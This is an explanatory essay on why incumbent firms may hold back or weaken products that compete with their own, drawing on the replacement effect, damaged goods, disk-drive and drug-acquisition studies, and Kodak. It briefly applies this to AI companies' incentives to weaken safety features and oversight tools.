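# Do firms underinvest in products that threaten their core business, and what follows for AI safety

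## Why a firm may hold back a product that competes with its own

A firm that already earns profits in a market (an incumbent) often has less to gain from a new product than a firm that does not yet (an entrant), because some of the new sales replace the incumbent's existing ones. Economists call the lost sales cannibalisation and the weaker incentive the replacement effect. Kenneth Arrow made the argument in 1962, and Clancy and Dyèvre, in *Big firms have different incentives*, credit the name "replacement effect" to a 1988 textbook by Jean Tirole. The argument matters for AI safety because the companies that sell AI systems also build many of the features that protect people from those systems and many of the tools for checking on them, and some of these may reduce the companies' sales.

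In theory, though, the same firm may have good reason to hold back a new product or to rush it out, depending on what its rivals can do.

### The replacement effect and preemption

Suppose an old product earns its maker 100, and a new product would earn 130 and cost 50 to develop. An entrant with no existing product would gain 130 − 50 = 80. The incumbent would also give up the 100 it already earns, so developing the new product would leave it 20 worse off. Even a diligent, far-sighted incumbent would therefore develop the product only if it cost less than 30, while the entrant would do so at any cost below 130.

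Arrow's own setting was narrower. He assumed that the invention is a cheaper way of making an existing good, that the monopolist faces no competition of any kind, and that the inventor can keep others from using the invention forever (Gilbert 2006, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*). He called an invention drastic if it makes the old method irrelevant. Say a unit costs 10 to make the old way. If the inventor's most profitable price is 8, the old producer cannot match it without a loss, and the invention is drastic. If that price would be 12, the inventor has to stay just under 10 to keep the old producer out, and the invention is nondrastic. Arrow showed that in both cases a monopolist gains less from the invention than a competitive inventor does. In the nondrastic case, this is because a monopolist sells fewer units than a competitive industry would, so the same saving per unit adds up to less.

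Incentives are less clear for new products than for cheaper production methods, because an incumbent can sell the old and new products side by side and charge different customers different prices, which an entrant with only the new product cannot do. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, report that a monopolist can have a stronger incentive than an entrant to develop the new product when it merely suits different tastes, but that in the existing literature it cannot when the new product is plainly better than the old. Gilbert reads one model from 1998 the other way, so this second result is not quite settled. The case for the replacement effect is strongest where the new product makes the old one obsolete.

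The reasoning so far assumes that the new product stays off the market unless the incumbent makes it. If a rival could launch it instead, the incumbent may have more to gain from the product than the rival does. For example, if the old product would survive the competition, a rival's launch might leave the incumbent with 40 and the rival with 50. The incumbent would then be choosing between 130 and 40, rather than between 130 and 100. Before development costs, moving first is worth 90 to the incumbent, while the rival can gain at most 50. If development costs 50, the incumbent is still 40 better off by moving first, but the rival only breaks even.

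Economists call this preemption. Richard Gilbert, who wrote the survey, and David Newbery modelled it in 1982 as something close to an auction for a patent, in which the firm that spends the most is certain to win. The incumbent outbids the rival whenever one firm alone would earn more than two competing firms would earn together. In this example, one firm alone would earn 130, and two competing firms would earn 40 + 50 = 90.

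Preemption gives an incumbent a reason to develop a technology, but not necessarily to sell it. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 from its old product and would earn only 95 from the new one. It would rather keep selling the old product. But if a rival held the patent, the incumbent's profit would fall to 40, so the patent is worth 60 to the incumbent, compared with 50 to the rival. The incumbent may therefore pay for the technology and not use it, which is known as shelving.

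The result depends on strong assumptions, which Gilbert lists. Spending must secure the patent with near certainty, the patent must block every other way into the market, the incumbent must have no competitors in the old product, and the winner must be unable to make a deal with the loser. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, challenged the last assumption, arguing that if firms can sell patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race, because it can sell its patent to the incumbent and the two can divide the monopoly profit.

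In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum changed a different assumption, letting spending raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it. In her model, a firm that spends at a given rate has a constant chance *h* of making the discovery in each unit of time, so the probability that it has succeeded by date *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*). When the invention is drastic, the incumbent now invests less than the challenger and no longer preempts it. The incumbent collects its old profits until someone succeeds, so an early discovery ends those profits sooner, while the challenger has no such profits to lose.

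The earlier numbers illustrate this in a much simpler model than Reinganum's. Let *p* be the chance that a rival will bring out the product if the incumbent does nothing. If a rival's success would wipe out the old product, having the new one is worth 130 − 100(1 − *p*) = 30 + 100*p* to the incumbent, which is less than the entrant's 130 unless *p* is 1. If the old product would still be worth 40 after a rival's success, the new one is worth 30 + 60*p* to the incumbent, which exceeds the development cost of 50 once *p* is above one third. The firm would then hold back if it put the chance of a rival product at one in ten, but go ahead if it put it at one in two.

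The replacement effect tends to outweigh preemption when the incumbent feels safe, success is uncertain, and the new product would make the old one worthless. Preemption tends to be stronger when a rival is close behind, research spending reliably produces results, and the old product would still compete with the new one. Gilbert reports that, even when discovery is uncertain, it is easy to construct examples in which preemption leads the incumbent to invest at more than twice the entrant's rate.

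Low spending alone does not prove the replacement effect, because a firm may also spend little for reasons unrelated to its old product. In some models of patent races that Gilbert reviews, a leader with a large stock of past research can rely on it and spend less on new research. And where rivals can copy a discovery freely, the firm that paid for it may get little of the benefit.

### Damaged goods

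Instead of shelving a product, a firm can sell a version that it has deliberately made worse so that it does not compete with the more profitable version. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) named this practice and developed a theory of it. The firm does this to charge different buyers different prices. For example, a product might have 200 possible buyers and, for simplicity, no production costs.

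| | Value of the full version | Value of the weak version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 keen buyers | 100 | 50 |
| 100 casual buyers | 40 | 35 |

If the firm sells only the full version, it does best to charge 100 and not sell to casual buyers. It earns 10,000, compared with 8,000 if it charged everyone 40. If it adds the weak version at 35, keen buyers could gain 15 by buying it, because they value it at 50. To keep them buying the full version, the firm has to cut that version's price to 85, which also gives them a gain of 15. It then sells 100 units at 85 and 100 at 35, and earns 12,000.

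Whether selling a weak version raises profit depends on which buyers the damage affects most. Suppose the weak version were worth half as much as the full one to everybody, so 50 to keen buyers and 20 to the others. The firm would have to sell it at 20. Keen buyers would gain 30 by choosing it, so the firm would have to cut the price of the full version to 70, and total revenue would be 9,000, less than before. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, proved the general rule. Let *v* be what a buyer would pay for the full version, λ(*v*) what the same buyer would pay for the weak one, and *c* the cost of making either. A weak version raises profit when (λ(*v*) − *c*)/(*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, for *v* around the price the firm would charge if it sold only the full version. This means the damage has to affect mostly features that the best-paying customers care about.

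The best-known example is the LaserPrinter E, which IBM released in 1990 as a cheaper version of its laser printer that ran at half the speed. *PC Magazine* found that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down, according to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017). The LaserPrinter E cost more to make than the faster printer (Hahn, *Damaged Durable Goods*, 2002), so savings on production cannot explain why IBM slowed it down.

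Whether a damaged good harms anyone depends on what the casual buyers would have had without it. In the example, they would have gone without the product, and the keen buyers pay 15 less than before. Deneckere and McAfee stressed that everyone can be better off. Hahn's result for durable goods is less favourable. There, casual buyers could have waited for the price of the full version to fall, and the firm uses the weak version partly to sell them something inferior before that happens.

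### Unwilling, unable, or up against a hard problem

When an incumbent's new product turns out badly, the replacement effect is only one of at least three possible explanations. The firm may also have lacked the skill to do better, or the problem may have been so hard that nobody could have done much better at the time.

*Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) distinguishes two senses in which an innovation can be radical. It is radical in the economic sense if customers prefer it to the old technology, so that the incumbent's investment takes sales from its existing products. It is radical in the organisational sense if it makes the firm's technical skills obsolete. Either can occur without the other, but digital photography was both for Kodak, whose expertise lay in the chemistry of film. Both can lead to low investment, because a firm may also sensibly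 spend little on something it expects to do badly. An outsider who sees only the budget cannot tell which reason was at work.

Unwillingness to invest doesn't explain every case, because firms sometimes spend heavily on a new product and still make a poor one. Makers of typesetting machines went through three major changes in technology. Interviews with their managers and engineers suggest that the established firms invested at least as much as the newcomers each time, but that their machines performed worse. Polaroid, the instant-camera company, set up an electronic imaging group in 1981 and later a microelectronics laboratory that cost about $30 million. By 1989 it was putting 42 percent of its research money into digital imaging, but it went bankrupt in 2001.

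Wu and colleagues suggest that such firms were willing to invest but steered the money towards versions of the new product that suited what they already had, such as factories, sales forces and brands. Much of Polaroid's early digital work aimed at a camera with a built-in printer, which would have kept using instant film. When the cash-register maker NCR bought a computer company in the 1950s, its salesmen were alarmed by binary arithmetic, so the engineers designed a decimal machine. Clayton Christensen's account of disk-drive makers is similar, except that existing customers did the steering. This is a real effect of the old business on the new product, but it is different from wanting the new product to fail.

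Clancy and Dyèvre offer a possible example from AI. Writing when Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, they suggested that it had underinvested in chatbots because these would draw advertising revenue away from its search engine. Google certainly had that incentive, but this doesn't show that the incentive caused its late start. Google could instead have found it hard to turn research into a product, or worried about the mistakes chatbots make.

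Comparisons can help explain why an incumbent failed to bring a new product to market. If firms with no old product to protect also failed, the problem was probably hard. If they succeeded while the incumbent spent heavily and failed, the better guess is that the incumbent lacked skill or chose a bad direction. If the incumbent had a working version and did not sell it, or sold it only where it had to, it is hard to avoid concluding that the firm was unwilling. More than one explanation can be true, in which case the most one can say is how much each contributed.

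### Degrees of deliberate weakness

"Deliberately weak" can describe anything from spending too little on a product to building one that cannot work. The table separates five degrees, which are not ranked by harm. For example, withholding a feature protects nobody, while leaving it off by default protects at least the people who find it.

| Degree | What the firm does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
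| Withheld | Owns a working technology and does not bring it to market (shelving) | Tests showing that it worked, and a record of the decision with the reasons for it |
| Underfunded | Gives the project too little money, staff or time to succeed | Budgets set against what the firm's own staff said the job required, or against comparable projects |
| Limited to where the law applies | Offers the feature only where, and as far as, a rule requires it (a compliance version) | The same product compared across countries, or before and after a rule took effect |
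| Hard to find or off by default | Ships a feature that works but that few people will use | Usage figures, the steps it takes to switch the feature on, and signs that the firm knew the effect of the default |
| Built to fail | Designs the feature so that it performs badly | Code, hardware or design documents showing that the firm added the weakness on purpose |

A compliance version is the easiest of these for an outsider to establish. If a feature works in one country but is missing in a neighboring one, the firm clearly has the skill to provide it, so only cost or willingness can explain the gap. Underfunding is probably the hardest to establish because, as Clancy and Dyèvre say of the replacement effect in general, one is looking for research that did not happen.

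Products from the damaged-goods literature show how much an outsider can learn without internal documents. Sharp once sold a cheap DVD player in the United States that apparently could not play European discs. McAfee describes how enthusiasts found that it could. The plastic cover of the remote control hid the necessary button, and cutting a hole in the plastic restored the function. Sharp was therefore able to offer the function, much as the extra chips in IBM's printer showed that IBM was able to offer a faster one.

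Observing a firm's behaviour from outside is usually less conclusive. Consultants had told McAfee that the courier FedEx holds back its second-day parcels so that customers will keep paying for next-day delivery. In March 2006 he sent parcels by both services from Pasadena to four addresses. Tracking records showed that three of the second-day parcels sat in Los Angeles for a day and then made the journey in one day. McAfee concluded that FedEx does not hold back every second-day parcel but may somewhat reduce the quality of the slower service. The delays may not have been deliberate, however, since a parcel can also wait because the plane is full.

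### Which safety features compete with the product?

A substitute lowers demand for a firm's main product, and a complement raises it. The replacement effect concerns substitutes. Applying the argument to AI therefore requires knowing whether a given safety feature, such as an age check or a usage limit, is a substitute or a complement. The same is true of oversight tools, which let someone check what an AI system or its developer is doing.

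A limit on how long teenagers can talk to a chatbot works by reducing use, so it is more or less by definition a substitute, at least in the short run. A monitor that catches an AI agent's errors before they reach a customer's records is mostly a complement, because it lets cautious customers hand over work they would otherwise keep, though it could also reveal a problem that delays a profitable launch. Many tools are both substitutes and complements. A detector for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model writes, makes the model less useful to a student who wants to pass the text off as homework and more acceptable to a school deciding whether to buy it.

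When a tool reduces use by existing customers but attracts new ones, the developer has a reason to prefer a weak version. Suppose a feature would lose a company 8 units of profit from its existing users and bring in 5 from institutions that want reassurance. Adding it would leave the company 3 worse off. A weaker version that reassures the institutions just as well, but costs only 1 in lost use, would leave the company 4 better off. This is similar to selling damaged goods (deliberately degraded versions of a product), except that the buyers may not be able to tell which version they have.

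Safety features also differ from the product in Arrow's example because outsiders are less likely to supply them. In the example, an entrant earns the 80 that the incumbent passes up, so the new product still reaches the market. A safety feature seldom earns much on its own, and an outsider who wants to build one may need access to the model or to user accounts that only the developer can grant. A developer that expects a strict rule or an independent tool could still have a reason to preempt it by releasing its own feature first, though not necessarily to make that feature good. The question for each age check, watermark detector or monitor is therefore whether it lowers or raises demand for the product it comes with, and among which customers.

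## Hard disk drives and drug projects: what has been measured

Economists have studied the timing of new products most closely in the hard disk drive industry. From the 1970s to the 1990s the disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches, and many firms that did well with one size never made the next. Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, compared the industry to fruit flies, which geneticists study because a whole generation lives and dies in a day.

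### Listening to the best customers

Christensen thought the established drive makers were listening to their best customers, rather than mainly protecting old sales. Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by the mid-1980s, but its main customers built desktop computers and wanted more storage than the small drives could yet offer, so Seagate put the project aside. Conner Peripherals, a start-up, sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, who cared more about size and weight. The small drives then improved until they were good enough for desktops too.

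The managers in Christensen's account expected their customers not to want the new product, whereas a firm that fears cannibalisation expects those customers to buy it. Conner's first buyers were not Seagate's main buyers, so a Seagate drive for portable computers would have replaced few of Seagate's existing sales. Christensen did allow that the fear can come true later. If a firm waits until the new product has reached its home market, its own version will mostly take sales from its existing products.

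The main criticism of the theory of disruptive innovation is that it rests on a collection of firms that failed, which cannot show how often firms in their position fail, or why. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked industry experts about 77 of the theory's standard examples and found that only seven had all four of the elements they checked. Even the disk-drive history doesn't fit the theory neatly. Drive makers with experience of earlier markets were more likely to enter a new one, and Seagate survived its late start and bought Conner in 1996.

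### Splitting the delay into its causes

Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to measure how much of the incumbents' delay cannibalisation caused. The data come from an annual trade publication that tracked the world's drive makers, and they cover 178 firms over 23 years. Across four changes of disk size, only about half of the incumbents ever made the new size, and those that did started about two years after the entrants.

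Igami analysed in detail the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers and so competed for the same buyers, whereas 14-inch drives went into mainframes and 8-inch drives into minicomputers. The shared market makes the analysis cleaner, but it also means he picked a case where cannibalisation was especially likely to matter.

He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes, which determines how many sales a new drive would take from the old one. He then inferred production costs by assuming that each firm chose the output that maximised its profit. These estimates let him calculate what a firm would earn in any year with any number of rivals. Finally, he modelled each firm's yearly decision. A firm with only the old drive could leave the industry, carry on, or pay a one-off cost to add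 the new drive. A potential entrant could pay to enter or give up.

Let *V*(old) be the expected future profit of a firm that makes only the old drive, *V*(both) that of a firm that makes both, and *V*(new) that of a firm that makes only the new one. Leaving aside random differences in cost between firms, an incumbent that adds the new drive instead of carrying on gains

β[*V*(both) − *V*(old)] − κ,

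where β discounts future profits (he set it at 0.88 a year) and κ is the one-off cost. An entrant gains β*V*(new) minus its own one-off cost. Cannibalisation shrinks the incumbent's bracket, because the new drive takes sales from the old one. Preemption works through the same values, since each of them depends on how many rivals already make the new drive. Igami then searched for the one-off costs that best reproduced what the firms had actually done.

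Igami estimated that cost at 1.99 for incumbents and 4.60 for entrants, so a higher cost of switching cannot explain why incumbents were slow. The two figures are not quite comparable, because an entrant also has to set up a business, which it can later sell for an estimated 4.00. Subtracting this leaves 0.60 for entrants, and Igami notes that they may have been better at the innovation itself. He could not calculate standard errors for these estimates, so their precision is unknown.

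With the model, he could remove one incentive at a time and see how far incumbents would still have trailed entrants. He measured the gap as the difference between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drive by each year, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Change to the model | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 10.32 |
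| No cannibalisation | Each incumbent becomes two independent firms, one for each drive | 5.27 |
| No preemption | Firms ignore the effect of their own choices on rivals | 16.45 |
| Equal costs | Incumbents and entrants both pay 3.30 | 51.73 |

Removing cannibalisation roughly halves the gap. Removing preemption widens it by 59 percent, so the incumbents had strong reasons to hurry as well as to wait. The estimated chance that an incumbent would adopt in a given year rose to 37 percent in 1988, when the market was about to take off, then fell to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and it was no longer profitable for another to start.

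The 2013 draft attributes at least 51 percent of the "timing gap" to cannibalisation, but the fall it reports, from 10.32 to 5.27, is 49 percent, with 51 percent remaining. The published version, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017), gives at least 57 percent and refers to an "innovation gap" instead. Its abstract does not explain the increase. The new wording may mean that the measure changed along with the estimate, but this is a guess. Together, the two versions support an estimate of around half, probably somewhat more, and little further precision.

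The result also depends on Igami's assumptions. Firms in the model foresee demand and production costs perfectly, which excludes the mistake at the centre of Christensen's account, that managers underestimated the new drive. If incumbents had often made that mistake, it would probably have appeared as a high one-off cost, because that estimate includes any reluctance the rest of the model can't explain. The estimated cost was low, which counts somewhat against Christensen. However, the data include potential entrants only if they had announced a 3.5-inch drive, but include incumbents whether or not they had shown interest in one. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from comparing keen firms with ordinary ones.

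A delay is also not necessarily a loss to society. In another simulation, Igami supposed that a patent rule, announced in advance, let only the first group of adopters ever make the new drive. Seven of the eleven incumbents adopted immediately. Weaker competition hurt consumers, but total welfare up to 1998 was 0.5 percent higher than in the baseline because fewer firms paid to develop the same thing.

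### Buying a rival's drug and stopping it

An incumbent can also deal with a threatening product by buying it. In the early 2000s the drug company Questcor had a US monopoly with Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, argued that Questcor had thwarted a challenge to its monopoly.

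In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) studied how common such deals are. In their theory, preemption gives the incumbent a reason to buy a project, and the replacement effect then gives it a reason to stop the work. They followed 16,015 drug projects begun between 1989 and 2010 through changes of ownership. They counted a project as overlapping with its buyer's business only if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition by the same mechanism. Two drugs that treat high blood pressure by different mechanisms would not count, since patients may take them together. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own.

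Companies seldom announce that they have abandoned a drug, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for evidence that each project was being developed in a given year, such as a new trial or patent application. Before the purchase, overlapping and non-overlapping projects developed at similar rates. Afterwards, the yearly chance of any development was about 17.5 percent for non-overlapping projects and 13.4 percent for overlapping ones, which is 23.4 percent lower. Most of the difference came from projects that stopped permanently right after the purchase, and the researchers found no sign that buyers were merely developing overlapping drugs more slowly.

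To turn this into a number of killer acquisitions, they assumed that overlapping deals come in two kinds. In one, the buyer never develops the drug. In the other, it develops the drug as often as a buyer without overlap would. If ν is the share of overlapping deals made to kill the project, then

13.4 = ν × 0 + (1 − ν) × 17.5,

and ν is about 23.4 percent. Overlapping deals make up 22.7 percent of all acquisitions, and multiplying the two gives 5.3 percent, or about 46 acquisitions a year. Comparing with projects that nobody bought, which had a 19.9 percent chance of development, raises the estimate to 7.4 percent, or 63 a year. Cunningham and colleagues call these conservative, because a buyer with a similar drug should if anything be better placed to develop the new one.

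The calculation assumes that the whole shortfall is due to a motive that nobody observed. The evidence for that motive is that the shortfall is concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where the incumbent has most to lose. The researchers found no significant drop where competition was stronger. The shortfall also seems larger when the buyer's own patent has more than five years to run, though the sample for that comparison is small and the result is sensitive to the choice of controls.

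The most suggestive evidence comes from a US rule that firms must notify the authorities before completing deals above a certain value. Only overlapping deals cluster just below that threshold. Among acquisitions just below it, 1.8 percent of projects eventually reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent just above it. Cunningham and colleagues found no comparable difference around a lower, made-up threshold.

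They also checked several innocent explanations. If buyers were keeping the best of several projects and dropping the rest, the effect should have been weaker for targets with only one drug, but it was stronger. Only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for the buyers, fewer than one would expect if the buyers had wanted the scientists. If overlapping targets were already failing, buyers should have paid less for them, but the difference in price was not significant.

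A buyer with a similar drug may understand the science better and recognise a failing project sooner. This explanation, which the consultancy Economists Incorporated raises in *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, is harder to dismiss. A buyer who knows more before the purchase should avoid bad projects, so the explanation works best if the bad news arrives afterwards. Even then, it doesn't obviously explain why deals bunch below the notification threshold. It could still account for part of the 23.4 percent, which would lower the estimated number of killer acquisitions. *Killing Innovation*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that closer review would raise costs for everyone without stopping the harmful deals, because buyers have neutral or even pro-competitive motives in so many overlapping deals.

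In *Ex-post evaluation*, a study commissioned by the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) looked at individual deals. They started from 6,315 pharmaceutical transactions between 2014 and 2018, including licences and research agreements as well as takeovers. They could establish what 3,193 of them covered, and 240 of those brought together closely overlapping drug projects. In 183 of the 240, at least one overlapping project later stopped. This count alone doesn't show that the deals ended the projects, because most drug candidates fail whoever owns them. Earlier research that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a failure rate above 80 percent.

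Buccirossi and colleagues removed the cases with an apparent technical or clinical reason for stopping, which left 92 deals. They then read company reports, press coverage and trial records for about half of these. In three deals, the drug was still in development. They think the remaining 89, or 37 percent of the overlapping deals, deserve further scrutiny, but public information was rarely enough to confirm or rule out a killer acquisition. Of these deals, about 3.4 a year were mergers or acquisitions, far fewer than the 46 to 63 in the earlier estimate. But the two counts are hard to compare because the European study left out projects that had not reached clinical trials and many deals whose contents were not public.

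### Incumbents that innovated, and incumbents that tried and did badly

Disk drives and drug acquisitions could be unusual. In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) objected that the belief that incumbents are slow to innovate rested on case studies of specialised products, such as medical scanners and office telephone exchanges. They assembled a larger set of radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. A product counted as radical if it used a substantially different core technology and gave customers substantially more benefit. For each one, they recorded whether the firm that first sold it had also sold the previous generation. They concluded that the conventional wisdom about incumbents "may not always be valid".

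They also explain why an incumbent might do well. It knows the customers, has their trust and controls distribution. It can also wait for sales to take off, whereas a start-up may run out of money first. According to earlier research they cite, sales took an average of 5.8 years to take off for new products launched after the Second World War, and 17.7 years for those launched before it.

This is good evidence against the idea that incumbents cannot produce radical innovations, but weaker evidence against the replacement effect. An incumbent may have launched a product to preempt a rival that was close behind, and would otherwise have waited. A list of products that reached the market also omits any that a firm shelved.

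Rebecca Henderson's 1993 study examined photolithography, a method of making computer chips. Makers of the industry's machines, called aligners, changed how they put them together in four waves. *The Other Disruption* (2017) points out that prices stayed stable throughout, whereas Christensen's newcomers typically arrive with a cheaper product at the bottom of the market. Henderson found that incumbents invested less than entrants in radical change, as the replacement effect predicts, but also that the incumbents' research on it was less productive. Chandy and Tellis report that she used the words "underinvestment" and "incompetence".

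The incumbents got less for each dollar they spent, which suggests that their experience with the old machines had become a handicap. Reluctance alone would probably have reduced their spending but not what they got for each dollar. The disk-drive incumbents seem to have been in a different position, because Igami estimated that they could add the new drive more cheaply than entrants could enter with it. Whether an incumbent's weak product reflects unwillingness or inability varies between industries, even when the timing looks the same from outside.

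### How common and how strong the effect is

In disk drives, the replacement effect was strong enough to account for about half of incumbents' delay relative to entrants, even though incumbents' cost advantage and the threat of rivals encouraged them to move sooner. This estimate covers only one change of technology in one industry, and a model that assumed different beliefs might attribute a different share of the delay to the replacement effect.

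The drug evidence covers far more decisions than the disk drive evidence and suggests a real effect in a minority of them. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, fewer than a quarter of overlapping acquisitions were killer acquisitions, in which a firm buys a competing drug project to shut it down. They estimate that if overlapping projects had continued as often as projects that nobody bought, about 13 more drug projects a year would have stayed in development, an increase of 4.3 percent across the industry. The loss could be large for patients who might have used those drugs, but the figures do not support the view that incumbents routinely make killer acquisitions.

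The effect also depends heavily on competition. It was hard to detect where several similar drugs were already on the market, and the disk-drive incumbents would have waited much longer without rivals to preempt. An incumbent is most likely to hold back when it has a profitable product, few competitors and years of patent protection left.

These rates may not apply to products that a firm invents itself. Acquisitions and clinical trials leave public records, but a company can drop an internal project without outsiders learning that it existed. How often that happens is unknown, and the evidence has to come from the records of individual firms.

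## Kodak and digital photography

Kodak, an American company, dominated amateur photography for most of the twentieth century. Some of its managers wanted to protect film, but the company also spent decades developing digital cameras. For a time it sold more of them in the United States than anyone else, but it made little or no money from them. Kodak is nonetheless the usual example of a firm that refused to compete with itself. In the popular version, a Kodak engineer invented the digital camera in 1975, his managers hid it to protect film, and this eventually bankrupted the company in 2012.

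### What film earned

George Eastman, Kodak's founder, estimated that each camera sold would lead to sales of at least twenty rolls of film. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) describes how he cut the price of his cheapest camera from $25 in 1888 to $1 in 1900 and made his profit on the film. Customers also paid for developing and prints, which used Kodak's chemicals and paper.

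Kamal Munir of the University of Cambridge puts Kodak's gross margin on film, before costs such as research and marketing, at close to 70 percent. After those costs, film and photographic supplies still earned $1.6 billion on sales of $7.1 billion in 1990, or about 23 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Colour film was so hard to make that only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously challenge Kodak. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital division, explains in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016) that the factory had to lay as many as 24 chemical layers on plastic moving at 300 feet per minute, in the dark.

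Kodak earned money on a digital camera only once, when it sold the camera. Larry Matteson, a former Kodak executive, told *The Economist* that film made 70 cents of profit on the dollar and that digital would make perhaps five cents at most (reprinted in *Dead Media Beat*, 2012). On those figures, Kodak needed at least $14 of digital sales to replace the profit on each $1 of film. The replacement effect was therefore unusually strong, and Kodak's best reason to sell digital cameras to its film customers was that a competitor would otherwise sell to them.

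### The 1975 prototype

Steven Sasson was a young electrical engineer at Kodak when his supervisor asked him to find a use for a new light-sensitive chip. By December 1975 he had built a portable camera around it, with a digital cassette recorder and a lens from a used-parts bin. The camera weighed about 8 pounds and took 23 seconds to store a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels, which Sasson then displayed on a television.

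Steve Sasson demonstrated his digital camera to groups of Kodak managers throughout 1976 under the title "Film-less Photography". In *Kodak: Plugged In – We Had No Idea*, he recalled that they asked why anyone would want to look at pictures on a television, how people would store them, and when consumers could buy such a camera. He could answer only the last question. He told PetaPixel for *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera* that matching the worst consumer film would take about 2 million pixels in colour, and that he had guessed from how fast chips were improving that this was 15 to 20 years away. Kodak obtained a patent in 1978 and otherwise kept the work private until 2001.

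Some managers disliked where the work was heading. When Sasson's supervisor asked whether it should continue, the head of the division replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail", according to an earlier draft by Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*. But he did approve it, and Sasson said in MegaPixel's interview *Steven Sasson* that his management largely supported him. Kodak said it did not sell the camera because the pictures were poor, the cameras would be expensive, and customers did not want to see photographs on a television.

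Those reasons hold up well, because companies with no film business to protect also struggled. Sony showed a prototype electronic still camera in 1981, expecting to charge about $660, but took six years to bring it to market. Canon began selling one first, in 1986, for $2,595. In a draft paper, Vinokurova and Kapoor suggest that Kodak may have delayed these rivals by demonstrating a device that showed film pictures on a television, but in the published article they instead attribute Sony's delay to poor image quality, high prices and the effort to agree on a standard disk. The fact-checking site Snopes calls the claim that Kodak hid the invention out of fear for film an oversimplification. In 1975 the problem was too hard, and Kodak had no working product to withhold.

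### The camera Kodak could have sold

The evidence that Kodak was unwilling to sell a digital camera is stronger for 1989. By then Sasson and his colleague Robert Hills had built a 1.2-megapixel camera with image compression and memory cards. BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak* describes the camera as good enough to sell. In a 2018 talk, which the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation describes in *Let Curiosity Drive You*, Sasson said the remaining barriers were business and culture. By his account, Kodak could have sold the camera but chose not to because it would have hurt the company's film business.

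If that is right, Kodak shelved the camera in the strict sense. But the claim depends on Sasson's memory, and confirming it would require a record of the decision made at the time. Kodak also probably gave up less than the story suggests. In 1991 it launched a 1.3-megapixel camera for professionals, which cost as much as $25,000 and needed a 5-kilogram storage unit on a shoulder strap, according to IEEE Spectrum. By 1994 Kodak had sold only 974 cameras in the series. The 1989 design may have been more convenient, but it would have had the same small market. In the 1980s, four-fifths of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50.

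Kodak was similarly reluctant about the QuickTake 100, a consumer digital camera that Apple launched in 1994. Kodak designed and built it on condition that it did not carry Kodak's name or look like a real camera. In *Inventor of 1st digital camera* (WTOP, 2023), Sasson said this was because "we were still afraid of cannibalizing film", and that Kodak had the technology but no business plan for it. Apple sold 80,000 in the first year, about eight times as many digital cameras as the whole industry had sold before. The fear of cannibalisation affected the name on the camera and probably the marketing, but it did not keep the camera off the market.

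### Forecasts of the end of film

Kodak's managers knew that film would not last. As early as 1978, the company was forecasting internally that digital technology would replace it in the 2000s. Matteson predicted that government reconnaissance would switch first, then professionals, then the mass market, all by 2010. *How Kodak Failed* (Global News Siliguri, 2018) reports that a study by Vince Barabba, who left Kodak in 1985, treated the first megapixel camera as a sign that digital photography could stand on its own, and that Kodak's own laboratory built one in 1986. The forecasts were good, since digital cameras began to outsell film cameras in 2002.

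Kodak's managers did not know which year to prepare for. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, recalled that Kodak had expected digital photography to arrive quickly and had to find an interim strategy when it didn't. Overestimating the speed of the change led to large losses.

An accurate forecast can also encourage delay, since a firm that expects its old product to last another twenty years can reasonably keep selling it for most of that time. Vinokurova and Kapoor report in a draft that Kodak's managers had no clear plan for making money from digital products and tried to postpone the shift to digital in their most profitable markets, amateur photography and cinema film. Sasson thought their mistake was to believe that knowing more about the technology than anyone else would let them control the timing.

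### Film with a digital preview

Meanwhile, Kodak preferred products that added digital features to film. With the Photo CD, launched in 1992, a photo shop developed a customer's film and also put the pictures on a disc. In 1996 Kodak launched Advantix, a film system that was easier to load and offered three shapes of print. One model, the Advantix Preview, showed the user a digital image of each shot but recorded the photograph on film, so every picture still required film and developing. Kodak spent more than $500 million developing and launching Advantix, but it flopped, and Kodak stopped making the cameras in 2004.

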